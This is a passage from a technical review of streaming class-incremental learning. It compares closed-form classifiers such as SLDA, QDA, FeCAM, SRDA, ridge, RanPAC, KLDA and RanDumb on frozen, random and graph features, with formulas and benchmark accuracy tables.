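Less abrupt changes do not remove the problem entirely. Caccia and colleagues blended each group of CIFAR-10 classes gradually into the next, with an average of two classes per batch. Protecting old classes from new ones still helped without a sharp boundary: plain replay with 100 stored images per class reached 42.7%, while ER-AML, a close relative of ER-ACE, reached 55.2%.

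Grouping the classes differently can also change which method looks best. Li and colleagues took 50 classes from five datasets of objects, clothes, digits and letters, and grouped them first by dataset and then at random. RanPAC's final accuracy was 87.1% with separate datasets and 58.0% with random mixtures, while MoE-Adapter4CL's rose from 52.9% to 76.8%. RanPAC uses the first group to adapt its features. Given fixed features, its head does not depend on the order, so the drop probably comes from that first group. Ten random permutations of CORe50's categories would not reveal such an effect, because they change the sequence of categories but not the type of stream.

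CORe50 also has 600 training frames for every category, and ImageNet is nearly as balanced. In a natural stream, a few classes may supply most of the examples, and SLDA's shared covariance matrix would then mostly reflect those classes. The classes also don't change in appearance partway through these streams, so the experiments don't measure the accuracy SLDA could lose by giving its oldest examples as much weight as its newest.

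## Comparisons of classifiers on the same frozen features

On ImageNet, SLDA's Omega-all was about 0.10 below that of an output layer trained offline on the same frozen features. A better classifier could close this gap without changing the features, and might even outperform the offline layer, which is itself only linear. Several methods related to SLDA aim for this improvement. Like SLDA, they compute the classifier from running totals, and they differ mainly in how they model the shape of each class's feature distribution.

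### From one covariance matrix to many

Many recent versions of nearest class mean replace Euclidean distance with the cosine similarity $z\cdot\mu_k/(\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert)$, which compares only the directions of the vectors. Like Euclidean distance, it ignores how features vary or correlate within a class.

Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FeCAM*, examined when plain Euclidean distance is good enough. They trained a network on 50 of CIFAR-100's classes, froze it and added the other 50. Euclidean distance classified the original classes very well, but Mahalanobis distance was far more accurate on the new ones, whose features had larger and more uneven spreads. Training seems to pull the classes it covers into compact, round clusters, but not the classes that arrive later. Covariance information therefore matters most for the classes a streaming learner has to add.

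With a separate covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ for each class, the score in quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) is

$$-\tfrac12\log|\Sigma_k| - \tfrac12 (z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k) + \log\pi_k.$$

Suppose two equally common classes are described by a single feature. Class A has mean 0 and variance 1, and class B has mean 3 and variance 9. QDA assigns a point to A only if it lies between −2.31 and 1.56. SLDA pools the two variances and puts one boundary halfway between the means, at 1.5. It therefore assigns −4 to A, although −4 is four standard deviations from A's mean and only 2.3 from B's.

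FeCAM also uses one covariance matrix per class, but leaves out the term $\log|\Sigma_k|$. Goswami and colleagues found that the new classes' much larger variances made distances to different classes incomparable, so they rescale every matrix to have ones on its diagonal. This keeps the correlations between features but discards each feature's scale within the class. In the one-feature example, the classes' matrices differ only in scale, so FeCAM's boundary would again be at 1.5. FeCAM also takes the square root of each feature to make its distribution less skewed, and applies shrinkage so that it can invert the matrices.

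Khawand, Hanappe and Colliaux (2023), in *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, adapted a compromise between SLDA and QDA that the statistician Jerome Friedman had proposed in 1989. Streaming regularised discriminant analysis (SRDA) uses

$$\bar\Sigma_k = \alpha\,\Sigma_k + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma,$$

which gives SLDA at $\alpha=0$ and QDA at $\alpha=1$. On ImageNet, with Hayes and Kanan's features and protocol, QDA had an Omega-all of 0.677, SLDA 0.752 and SRDA, at $\alpha = 0.55$, 0.801. SRDA thus closed about half of the gap between SLDA and the offline output layer.

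QDA makes weaker assumptions than SLDA but does worse because it has too little data to estimate each class's covariance matrix. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and each class supplies about 1,300 images. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the variances estimated from 1,300 examples would range from about 0.14 to 2.65. QDA divides by these estimates, so it would exaggerate squared differences sevenfold in the direction with the lowest estimate. Mixing in the shared matrix, which is estimated from the images of all classes, reduces this distortion.

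On ImageNet, SRDA needs about 1.05 gigabytes for its matrices, compared with 0.001 gigabytes for SLDA, and took 12 hours to run, compared with 30 minutes. It also needs a value for $\alpha$. Khawand and colleagues chose theirs by grid search after training, which takes little computation because the two kinds of covariance are not combined until then. The search requires held-out labelled examples, however, and if there is no validation set, they suggest storing a small number of examples, with the same number from each class.

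### The ridge classifier and SLDA

A ridge classifier treats classification as regression. It aims at a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

$$W = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}C, \qquad G = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top, \qquad C = [\,s_1, \dots, s_K\,].$$

$G$ is the second-moment matrix $M$ that SLDA can keep, and the columns of $C$ are SLDA's class sums. A learner with these totals can therefore compute either classifier at any time. *ACIL* (2022) describes a recursive version of the ridge classifier that gives the same result as fitting it to all past and present data together. The rank-one formula for SLDA's inverse works here unchanged because $\lambda I$ stays fixed as examples accumulate.

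The two classifiers use the totals differently. SLDA subtracts the class means before it measures spread, whereas $G$ contains both the spread within classes and the positions of the means:

$$G = N\Sigma + \sum_k n_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top.$$

Let the columns of $U$ be the class means, let $\Pi$ be the diagonal matrix of class frequencies, and let $W_{\text{SLDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}U$ hold SLDA's weight vectors. With $\lambda=0$, a standard matrix identity gives

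$$W_{\text{ridge}} = W_{\text{SLDA}}\left(\Pi^{-1} + U^\top W_{\text{SLDA}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Each ridge weight vector is therefore a mixture of SLDA's weight vectors. For $\lambda>0$ the formula still holds if $\Sigma+(\lambda/N)I$ replaces $\Sigma$ throughout.

In the earlier four-point example, the ridge classifier gives the point (−2, 0.4) a score of −0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, so it chooses B, whereas SLDA chooses A. They differ because this ridge classifier has no biases. If every example gets an extra feature equal to 1, the ridge classifier also chooses A. With two equally common classes, no penalty and this extra feature, it always draws the same boundary as SLDA. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) states that its ridge classifier and LDA are the same if the classes are equally common and every feature averages zero, but LDA's biases would also have to be equal.

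With three or more classes, a constant feature is not enough. If three equally common classes lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, the best straight line for the middle class is flat, at a score of 1/3, and one of the outer classes scores higher everywhere except exactly at 0. The ridge classifier therefore almost never predicts the middle class, while SLDA predicts it between −0.5 and 0.5. Statisticians call this masking. It is less likely with many features, because the class means then rarely lie on a line, but it can still happen with 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions, because their means cannot all be linearly independent.

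### Lifting the features into more dimensions

McDonnell and colleagues add dimensions before fitting the ridge classifier. Their method, RanPAC, multiplies the feature vector by a fixed matrix $P$ of random numbers and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$h = \max(0, Pz).$$

For a vision transformer with 768 features, $h$ has 10,000 entries. $P$ never changes, so it causes no forgetting. *LoRanPAC* (2024) uses the same kind of random features but keeps only the largest singular values of the lifted data.

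The ReLU step is essential because without it, the score $w\cdot(Pz)$ equals $(P^\top w)\cdot z$, which is still a linear function of the original features. McDonnell and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Leaving out the ReLU removed the whole benefit, even with very many random projections.

With ReLU, a flat boundary in the new space can bend in the original one. For example, ReLU can map two features $x$ and $y$ to four: $\max(0,x)$, $\max(0,-x)$, $\max(0,y)$ and $\max(0,-y)$. The points where these four numbers add up to 1 form a flat boundary in four dimensions. In the original plane, this boundary is the diamond $|x|+|y|=1$, which can separate a class in the centre from one that surrounds it. With thousands of random projections, the boundary can bend in many more places and approximate a smooth curve.

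Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, use cosines instead of ReLU. Their kernel LDA (KLDA) computes $D$ random Fourier features,

$$h_j(z) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_j\cdot z+\beta_j),$$

where each $\omega_j$ comes from a Gaussian with variance $1/\sigma^2$ in every direction and each $\beta_j$ is a random angle. It then applies ordinary LDA to them. To see what the cosines achieve, multiply the features of two inputs and use $2\cos a\cos b = \cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b)$. The second cosine contains $2\beta_j$ and averages out to zero, so

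$$h(z)\cdot h(z') \approx \mathbb{E}\cos\big(\omega\cdot(z-z')\big) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is the Gaussian, or radial basis function, kernel. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The approximation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$ and is about 0.01 for KLDA's 5,000 features.

The inner product of $h(z)$ with a class mean is then approximately the average kernel similarity between $z$ and all the examples of that class. In the original feature space, this average is made up of smooth bumps, one around each past example, even though the learner has stored none of the examples. LDA's linear score combines such averages, so its boundaries can curve around clusters of almost any shape.

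Momeni and colleagues give values of $\sigma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, which in this formula would make almost every pair of texts completely dissimilar. The reported values are probably closer to an inverse width, so anyone reproducing the method should check how $\sigma$ is defined.

For 768 original features and 100 classes, the methods store roughly the following:

| Classifier | Stored statistics | What it assumes about classes | Numbers stored |
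|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | Means | Round, equal spread | 0.08 million |
| SLDA | Means, one matrix | Same shape | 0.67 million |
| Ridge | Sums, one matrix | No particular distribution | 0.67 million |
| QDA, FeCAM | Means, one matrix per class | Own shape | 59 million |
| SRDA | Means, one matrix per class, one shared | Own shape, close to the shared one | 60 million |
| KLDA, 5,000 features | Random projection, means, one matrix | Same shape after lifting | 29 million |
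| RanPAC, 10,000 features | Random projection, sums, one matrix | No particular distribution | 109 million |

The lifted methods have a high fixed cost but grow slowly. With 1,000 classes, KLDA would need 34 million numbers and QDA 590 million.

### Which joint training?

In *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, Momeni and Liu (2025) argue that classifiers of this kind now match joint training, and that class-incremental learning is ready for practical use. "Joint training" can mean training only a head on the frozen features with all the data available, or training the whole network. Their evidence comes from the KLDA experiments, in which Momeni and colleagues used the second, harder comparison. They trained the whole language model and a head on all the classes at once for 50 epochs.

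The datasets each have about 10,000 training texts. DBpedia consists of Wikipedia articles and the other three of requests to dialogue systems. With features from BART, a language model with about 140 million weights, final accuracy was as follows:

| Method | CLINC, 150 classes | Banking, 77 classes | DBpedia, 70 classes | HWU, 64 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 83.6% | 71.1% | 75.7% | 73.3% |
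| LDA | 93.7% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| KLDA | 95.9% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 87.3% |
| Five KLDA heads, averaged | 96.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| Whole model, joint training | 95.3% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 88.6% |

The shared covariance matrix raises average accuracy over the four datasets by 14.7 points, and the random Fourier features add 1.7. A single KLDA head averages 92.4%, nearly the same as joint training's 92.5%. Averaging five heads beats joint training on three datasets, but the joint training result comes from only one model.

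Momeni and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other language models. The five-head version beat joint training in 14 of 20 cases, and the difference was never much more than two points either way. It did better in 10 of 12 cases with the three smaller models but in only 4 of 8 with the two larger ones, T5-3b and Mistral-7b. So for short texts, the claim holds up well even when the alternative is training the whole model. The small training sets may favor the five-head version, since fine-tuning a large model on about 65 to 145 examples per class can easily overfit.

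The claim is weaker for images. With DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, KLDA matched joint training of the whole network on CIFAR-10 and on Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. It trailed joint training by 1.3 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.6 to 3.3 points on a 200-class set of small ImageNet pictures, and both gaps were wider with the larger version of DINOv2. Momeni and Liu acknowledge these gaps and suggest that image features are not yet as general as language features.

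McDonnell and colleagues tested both kinds of joint training on seven image datasets, using vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. The full RanPAC method first adapts the network to the first group of classes. The figures below leave that step out, so the first four rows all concern frozen features:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB birds | Stanford Cars | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
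| Nearest class mean | 83.4% | 61.2% | 85.1% | 37.7% | 68.3% |
| Ridge | 87.0% | 67.6% | 86.8% | 62.2% | 74.7% |
| Ridge with random ReLU features | 89.0% | 71.8% | 88.7% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| Head only, joint training | 87.9% | 72.0% | 88.7% | 51.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network, joint training | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.5% | 86.9% | 86.3% |

The lifted ridge classifier matches or beats a jointly trained head on five of the seven datasets and trails it by at most 0.3 points on the other two. However, the plain ridge classifier beats the jointly trained head by more than 10 points on Stanford Cars, although both are linear classifiers on the same features. The 30 epochs of gradient training evidently didn't find the best linear head, so the jointly trained head's accuracy is not an upper bound.

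The lifted ridge classifier scores 8.6 points below joint training of the whole network on average, and 20.9 points below it on the car dataset. On the same dataset with DINOv2, KLDA scored 87.45% and joint training 87.47%. The classifiers differ, but the features probably explain most of the difference between these gaps, because joint training reached about 87% with either network. Whether a closed-form classifier matches joint training therefore depends a good deal on how well the feature extractor already separates the classes.

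The gap remains in 2026. Rao and colleagues report an average of 88.1% for joint training of a whole vision transformer on the four datasets in the table, and 79.9% for their own regularised classifier, which uses randomly projected features from a frozen vision transformer. The cars dataset again accounts for much of the difference, with 86.8% for joint training and 66.7% for their classifier.

### Results from 2026

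Rao and colleagues' classifier uses the same idea as SRDA, with separate weights for the class's own covariance, the average covariance and the identity matrix. It keeps only the 64 directions of greatest variance from each class's covariance, which for 768 features reduces the storage per class from about 590,000 numbers to 49,000. The score then splits into a linear part, as in SLDA, and a quadratic correction computed in those 64 dimensions.

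One experiment compared the regularised head with LDA and with a head trained by gradient descent on artificial features drawn from the stored Gaussians. It combined seven image datasets into 1,001 classes with at most 128 training images each. The extractor kept training during the stream, but in each comparison all three heads used the same network. In one of the more stable set-ups, with a transformer pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images, the regularised head reached 81.9% accuracy, the gradient-trained head 80.4% and LDA 78.3%. Across 45 combinations of network, training method and drift correction, the regularised head beat LDA in all 45 and the gradient-trained head in 44.

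LDA's disadvantage of a few points is fairly small given how much less it stores. Rao and colleagues also note that they have not yet validated their classifier in online learning. Their compression starts from a class's complete covariance matrix, so a single-pass learner whose classes recur would have to keep the full matrices or find a way to update the compressed ones.

The newest comparison uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions that turns both into vectors in the same space. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps CLIP frozen and combines two predictions. One comes from a Gaussian classifier with SRDA's mixture of covariances, and the other from the similarity between the image and written descriptions of each class. Learning to weight the descriptions requires gradient training on each group of classes, so the full method is not single-pass, although its Gaussian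 part could be.

Over nine datasets, each split into ten groups of classes, final accuracy averaged 72.4% for nearest class mean, 73.2% for SRDA, 75.9% for FeCAM and 80.6% for TAP. On ImageNet-R, TAP's Gaussian part alone finished at 81.3%, and adding the text descriptions raised this to 83.1%. SRDA finished at only 64.5%, despite using nearly the same formula as TAP's Gaussian part.

SRDA's score probably reflects its settings or update rule more than the underlying idea. When Wang and colleagues instead presented half the classes in the first group, SRDA's final accuracy on the cars dataset rose from 80.0% to 87.8%. The features and training images were the same, so a method that computes exact statistics would have scored the same both times, as FeCAM did on all nine datasets. One possible cause is the covariance formula that SRDA inherits from Hayes and Kanan, which depends on class order.

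Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment on ImageNet-R that varied only the mixture of class-specific and shared covariance matrices, which is the cleanest test of the shared-covariance assumption. Without the text descriptions, average incremental accuracy was 78.7% with separate matrices, 85.2% with one shared matrix and 86.6% with 10% of the class's own matrix and 90% of the shared one. Classes do differ in shape, but on this dataset ignoring the differences lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the mixture, while relying entirely on each class's own estimate lowered it by 7.9.

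### Few examples, odd shapes and unequal classes

The best mixture seems to depend on how much data each class has. On ImageNet, with about 1,300 images per class, $\alpha=0.55$ worked best. On ImageNet-R, with about 120 per class, the best value was 0.1, and Rao and colleagues likewise found that their classifier worked best with a small weight on the class's own covariance. The networks also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive. Nor does the amount of data explain every result. With CLIP features, FeCAM was 2.5 points worse than nearest class mean on the CUB birds, which have under 50 training images per class, but 9.2 points better on aircraft, where images are also scarce.

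Researchers disagree about whether random ReLU features suit a Gaussian classifier. McDonnell and colleagues argue that projecting to more dimensions brings the features closer to a Gaussian, while Rao and colleagues partly blame non-Gaussian ReLU features for their classifier's weaker results on some datasets. Rao and colleagues have the better case. For one fixed input, the entries of $Pz$ follow a Gaussian if $P$ is random, but this doesn't make the examples of a class Gaussian once $P$ is fixed, and the ReLU then sets many entries to zero. RanPAC can still succeed because least squares doesn't assume Gaussian features.

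Random ReLU features help most when a single mean describes a class poorly. DomainNet contains 345 kinds of object as photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, so each class probably forms several clusters. On frozen features from this dataset, McDonnell and colleagues measured accuracies of 46.4% for nearest class mean, 54.1% for ridge regression and 64.7% for ridge regression with random ReLU features. On VTAB, which has only 1,796 training images in 50 classes, the random features added 0.3 points to ridge regression's 91.9%.

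Extra dimensions also make a new class's mean less reliable when it is estimated from only a few examples, because the noise adds up across dimensions. Without shrinkage, after ten examples this noise adds about 500 to the expected squared Mahalanobis distance in KLDA's 5,000 dimensions, compared with about 51 in ResNet-18's 512.

In SLDA and TAP, large classes can dominate the shared covariance matrix. Rao and colleagues prevent this by averaging the class covariances, which protects small classes but gives their noisy estimates as much influence as reliable ones. If classes recur in the stream, the learner must also store a separate matrix for each class, because each class's share has to change as its count grows.

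The ridge classifier is more directly sensitive to class size because it fits a target of 0 for every example outside a class. Suppose $U^\top\Sigma^{-1}U$ is diagonal with every entry equal to 25, so the class means are perpendicular once the features are rescaled to equal spread. The formula linking ridge to SLDA then gives an input exactly at its class mean a score of 0.93 if the class makes up half the data, but only 0.20 if it makes up 1%. Borderline inputs therefore go to the larger class. SLDA without the $\log\pi_k$ term has no such direct bias. Rao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both assume equally common classes, so their results give little guidance for a household robot that sees cups a thousand times as often as corkscrews.

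Shrinkage is hard to tune under the same conditions. After each group of classes, RanPAC tests 17 values of $\lambda$ on a held-out fifth of that group's data. A learner that receives one example at a time would have to hold out some examples to do the same, and it has very few early in the stream.

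## Experiments that change the feature extractor

Changing the features can change SLDA's accuracy by tens of points, while better classifiers on the same frozen features usually improved on SLDA by a few points. On CIFAR-100, SLDA scores 19% on raw pixels and 87% on the features of a large pre-trained network. The order of the stream does not reduce its accuracy in either case.

### Fewer base classes, or another dataset

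Hayes and Kanan varied the number of ImageNet categories used in the base initialisation, then streamed all 1,000 categories through SLDA. With 50 base categories, SLDA's final top-5 accuracy was higher than iCaRL's, and with 75 it was also higher than End-to-End's. iCaRL and End-to-End both started from 100 categories.

Gallardo, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Self-Supervised Training Enhances Online Continual Learning*, went down to ten base categories and measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess. They also trained extractors without labels. One of their methods, SwAV, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to put both in the same cluster. For comparison, they trained an ordinary softmax head offline on the same features, with all 1,000 categories available:

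| Head and features | 10 base categories | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLDA, trained with labels | 9.5% | 20.7% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| SLDA, SwAV | 22.3% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Offline head, trained with labels | 10.4% | 26.8% | 34.3% | 41.6% |
| Offline head, SwAV | 31.1% | 35.8% | 39.5% | 44.8% |

When the base training uses labels and only ten categories, even the offline head reaches only 10.4%, so a better head could hardly have helped SLDA. Training a network to separate ten categories does not require it to keep information that would separate the other 990. SwAV trains without labels, so they don't determine what it discards, and its advantage is largest with the fewest base categories. However, fewer categories also meant fewer images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the base data's variety from that of its amount.

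At 100 categories, SwAV's features are better for the offline head but not for SLDA, which trails that head by 13 points. A ranking of extractors made with one head therefore may not hold for another. A softmax head trained online with replay reached 41.3% on the SwAV features, though it could store up to 735,000 feature vectors.

The results were similar when SLDA learned Places-365, a collection of images of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, using features learned from ImageNet. Going from 10 to 100 base categories raised its accuracy from 13.8% to 27.0% when the features were learned with labels, and from 24.1% to 30.9% when they were learned with Barlow Twins, another method that needs no labels.

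Hayes and Kanan also tested SLDA on CORe50 with an extractor trained only on ImageNet. On shuffled frames, its Omega-all was 0.920, compared with 0.976 when they first prepared the extractor and the covariance on 1,200 CORe50 frames. Part of that difference comes from the covariance, since the scores were 0.920 and 0.968 when both versions started from the same matrix of ones. When the categories arrived in sequence, the scores were 0.948 and 0.970. This gap is smaller, probably because the 1,200 frames then covered only two of the ten categories.

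Skipping the preparation therefore reduced performance only slightly here, but this is a fairly easy transfer because CORe50's objects include cups, mobile phones and remote controls, which are also ImageNet categories.

### Random features of raw pixels

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, removed the trained extractor altogether. Their method, RanDumb, turns a small colour image into a list of 3,072 pixel values, computes 25,000 random Fourier features from them and passes these to SLDA. It is essentially KLDA on raw pixels. It also learns from a mirrored copy of each image. The classes of CIFAR-100 arrived one at a time, with these final accuracies:

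| Method | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Nearest class mean on pixels | 10.4% |
| Nearest class mean on random features | 12.0% |
| SLDA on pixels | 19.0% |
| RanDumb: SLDA on random features | 28.6% |
| X-DER, the best replay method with 500 stored images | 15.6% |
| PEC, which trains a small network for each class | 26.5% |
| Joint training of a network, one shuffled pass | 33.0% |

Even SLDA on raw pixels beat every replay method in this comparison. The random features added only 1.6 points without a covariance matrix but 9.6 points with one, so the gain from each component depends on the other. The number of features is not the main reason they help, since RanDumb still scored about 21.6% with 1,000 random features, fewer than the number of pixel values. Random ReLU features like RanPAC's reached 23.1%.

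RanDumb stores no images, but it uses a lot of memory. The covariance matrix for 25,000 features has 625 million entries and takes 2.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The whole CIFAR-100 training set takes about 0.15 gigabytes, so a learner with room for that matrix could have kept every image. RanDumb's accuracy is still useful as evidence about features, and the method may be useful where privacy rules forbid keeping images.

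RanDumb does not always lead. On CIFAR-10 it scored 55.6%, against 58.9% for PEC and 74.2% for one-pass joint training. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100, which may make learning features from the stream more worthwhile. Methods with larger replay memories can also beat RanDumb. GDumb, which stores a balanced sample and trains a network on it from scratch when it needs to predict, reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, GDumb scored 12.6% with 2,000 stored images, against 11.6% for RanDumb. Prabhu and colleagues took most of the competing scores from other papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

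They also write that RanDumb bridges 70–90% of the gap to joint training, but these percentages are RanDumb's accuracy divided by joint training's, such as 28.6/33.0 = 87% on CIFAR-100. If the gap is measured from the 19.0% that SLDA gets on pixels, the random features close 69% of it.

### Are features learned online worse than random ones?

The 2023 evaluation by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that features learned online were comparable to those from shuffled training with equal computation. This seems to conflict with the title of the RanDumb paper, but both can be right, because shuffled training with so little computation also gives poor features. After one pass, jointly trained networks reached 33.0% in Prabhu and colleagues' experiments and 19.8% in Caccia and colleagues'. A ResNet-18 usually reaches about 75% on CIFAR-100 after a couple of hundred passes.

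The linear probing results from the 2023 evaluation count against the claim in the title, though. RanDumb's head is as good as one that LDA would fit to all the data at once, whereas the sorted stream had damaged the heads of the networks it beat. The comparison therefore reflects the quality of the heads as well as the features. With new heads trained on all the data, features learned with replay gave 44.9% accuracy and those learned with A-GEM gave 18.7%, compared with RanDumb's 28.6%.

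The two papers fitted the final head differently and used different streams, with classes arriving five at a time in the 2023 evaluation. Even so, the 16-point gap suggests that well-tuned replay learns better features than a random projection of pixels. Much of RanDumb's lead over replay probably comes from SLDA.

Prabhu and colleagues then replaced the random features with those of a frozen vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The resulting method is SLDA with a different shrinkage rule. The new features raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 86.8%. When classes arrived one at a time, SLCA, which keeps fine-tuning the same transformer, also scored 86.8% on CIFAR-100 but scored 18.2% on Stanford Cars, compared with 67.1% for the frozen features.

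The frozen features did worst on ImageNet-A, which covers 200 ImageNet categories with photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. SLDA reached 42.2%, while joint training of the whole transformer reached 70.8%. The extractor had already learned these categories from ordinary photographs, but that did not guarantee useful features for unusual ones.

### Untrained networks designed for images

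A random projection of pixels ignores which pixels are neighbours. CIRCLE, a 2026 method by Jučas and Pan, keeps the weights random but uses a network whose structure suits images. It passes each image through a small random convolutional network, cuts the output into patches and scans these in four directions with reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with fixed random weights. It builds several such extractors with different random weights, joins their features in groups, gives each group its own SLDA head and averages the heads' probabilities.

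Their setting is the cold start, which allows neither external pre-training nor a large first group of classes. They split CIFAR-100 into equal groups and compared CIRCLE with methods that train ResNet-18. EFC++ trains it throughout the stream and corrects its stored class statistics as the features change, while DS-AL trains it on the first group and then freezes it. Final accuracy was as follows:

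| Method | 10 groups | 20 groups | 50 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFC++ | 52.7% | 42.1% | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| DS-AL | 41.8% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 15.0% |
| CIRCLE | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

CIRCLE's score is constant because its running totals do not depend on how the classes are grouped. DS-AL and EFC++ lose accuracy as the groups shrink. With 100 groups, each group contains a single class, so a network training on it has no other class to distinguish it from. DS-AL then freezes a feature extractor that has learned almost nothing, and EFC++ has to correct its statistics 99 times.

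On TinyImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, EFC++ still led at 20 groups, but CIRCLE led at 50 or more. Jučas and Pan also divided the full ImageNet into 500 pairs of classes. After about 30 pairs, EFC++ had lost all accuracy on the first pair, which never happened to CIRCLE. That experiment had only two runs, and EFC++ had not finished after nearly five days.

CIRCLE also trains quickly. On CIFAR-100 in 20 groups, it took 2 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for EFC++. Prediction may be slower than with a single network, since every image has to pass through all the reservoirs.

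Randomness alone does not explain the 45.3%. Jučas and Pan put SLDA heads on ensembles of randomly initialised ResNet-18s and reached 31.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The scattering transform, a fixed bank of filters derived from theory, gave 22.9%, and feeding patches in sequence to a random recurrent network gave 13.6%. The 31.0% is close to the 34.9% that DS-AL reached after training ResNet-18 on its first five classes, so training on so few classes seems to have added little.

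The choice of head mattered about as much. On the same reservoir features, with CIFAR-100 in 20 groups, the heads scored:

| Head | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 15.0% |
| Diagonal LDA | 15.9% |
| QDA | 37.6% |
| Ridge | 37.8% |
| FeCAM-style, one matrix per class | 39.4% |
| SLDA | 45.3% |

Diagonal LDA rescales each feature by its variance but ignores correlations between features. It gained only 0.9 points over nearest class mean, so nearly all of SLDA's 30-point gain comes from accounting for those correlations. Random features are highly correlated because they haven't been trained to measure different things, and the shared covariance matrix corrects for this. In the KLDA experiments, which used features from a trained language model, the gain from using a shared covariance matrix was about half as large.

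SLDA was also the best head on the other two datasets. The ridge classifier fell to 5.5% on TinyImageNet and varied widely between runs. This looks more like a numerical or tuning problem than a fair measure of ridge regression.

Jučas and Pan tuned CIRCLE's settings separately for each dataset, as they did for the other methods, although they call its features data-free. The weights are never trained on images, but the tuned settings depend on the data, and a learner with a single pass through an unfamiliar stream could not tune them in advance. CIRCLE is also not competitive where pre-training is allowed. On CIFAR-100, SLDA with the frozen vision transformer was nearly twice as accurate as CIRCLE.

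### Random features on graphs

Random features come closer to trained ones on graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning*, nodes arrive in small batches, and a fixed random network combines each node's own attributes with those of a sample of its neighbours. Donghi, Zambon and their co-authors tried two such networks, UGCN and GRNF, with SLDA on top. They compared them with the best published online results for trained graph networks, most of which used replay:

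| Dataset, by class | Best trained online | UGCN and SLDA | GRNF and SLDA | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | 40.5% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 67.6% |
| Amazon Computer | 70.5% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| Arxiv | 35.9% | 55.7% | 52.7% | 58.6% |
| Roman Empire | 14.2% | 34.6% | 52.7% | 39.5% |

On the Amazon Computer and Roman Empire datasets, random features (GRNF) with SLDA even beat joint training of a standard graph network. In Roman Empire, neighbouring nodes tend to have different labels. A standard graph network blurs these differences by averaging over neighbours, while GRNF can preserve them.

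Freezing the extractor accounts for part of the improvement over online training. When replay replaced SLDA on the UGCN features, accuracy on CoraFull was 55.7%, so freezing accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain on that dataset. On Arxiv, replay on the same features reached only 15.1%, well below the trained networks, so the gain there came from SLDA.

The inputs in these graphs are also more useful to a random extractor than pixels are. In Arxiv, for instance, each paper's input is the average of the word embeddings from its title and abstract, and those embeddings were already learned from a large body of text.

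On a growing graph, a node's features can change even when the extractor is fixed, because they depend on the node's neighbours. Some neighbours may arrive after SLDA has added the node to its totals, so the proof that order makes no difference doesn't apply, even with exact updates. This may be one reason SLDA scored 52.7% on Roman Empire with GRNF, while a linear layer trained jointly on the final graph's features scored 71.5%.

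SLDA's advantage disappeared when the Arxiv papers arrived in date order, which made classes recur throughout the stream. With UGCN features, it scored 66.7%, compared with 67.6% for plain fine-tuning of a linear layer and 68.7% for replay. But SLDA still led clearly on Elliptic, a set of Bitcoin transactions also ordered by date.

### Specialised images

*An Analysis of Initial Training Strategies for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Petit, Soumm et al., 2023) is the largest comparison of extractors for SLDA. It covers 1,248 experiments, which combine 13 ways of preparing a network with three learning algorithms, 16 datasets and two ways of grouping the classes. The datasets included fungi, faces, paintings, logos and traffic signs. In the statistical analysis, preparation had the largest effect on average incremental accuracy, while the choice of algorithm mattered more for forgetting.

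SLDA's average accuracy over all the datasets ranged from 37.4% to 75.7%, depending on the extractor:

| How the extractor learned | ResNet-50, labels | ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | Transformer, labels | Transformer, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of classes only | 53.7% | 49.6% | – | – |
| External images only | 61.4% | 67.9% | 58.7% | 75.7% |
| External images, then first group | 65.3% | 71.8% | 37.4% | 45.9% |

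MoCo v3, like DINOv2, learns without labels. Fine-tuning on the first group raised ResNet-50's score by about four points but lowered the transformers' scores by more than 20. Whether to adapt an extractor before the stream therefore depends on the network and how it is trained. DINOv2 was also trained on about 150 million additional images, so its lead cannot be attributed to its training method alone.

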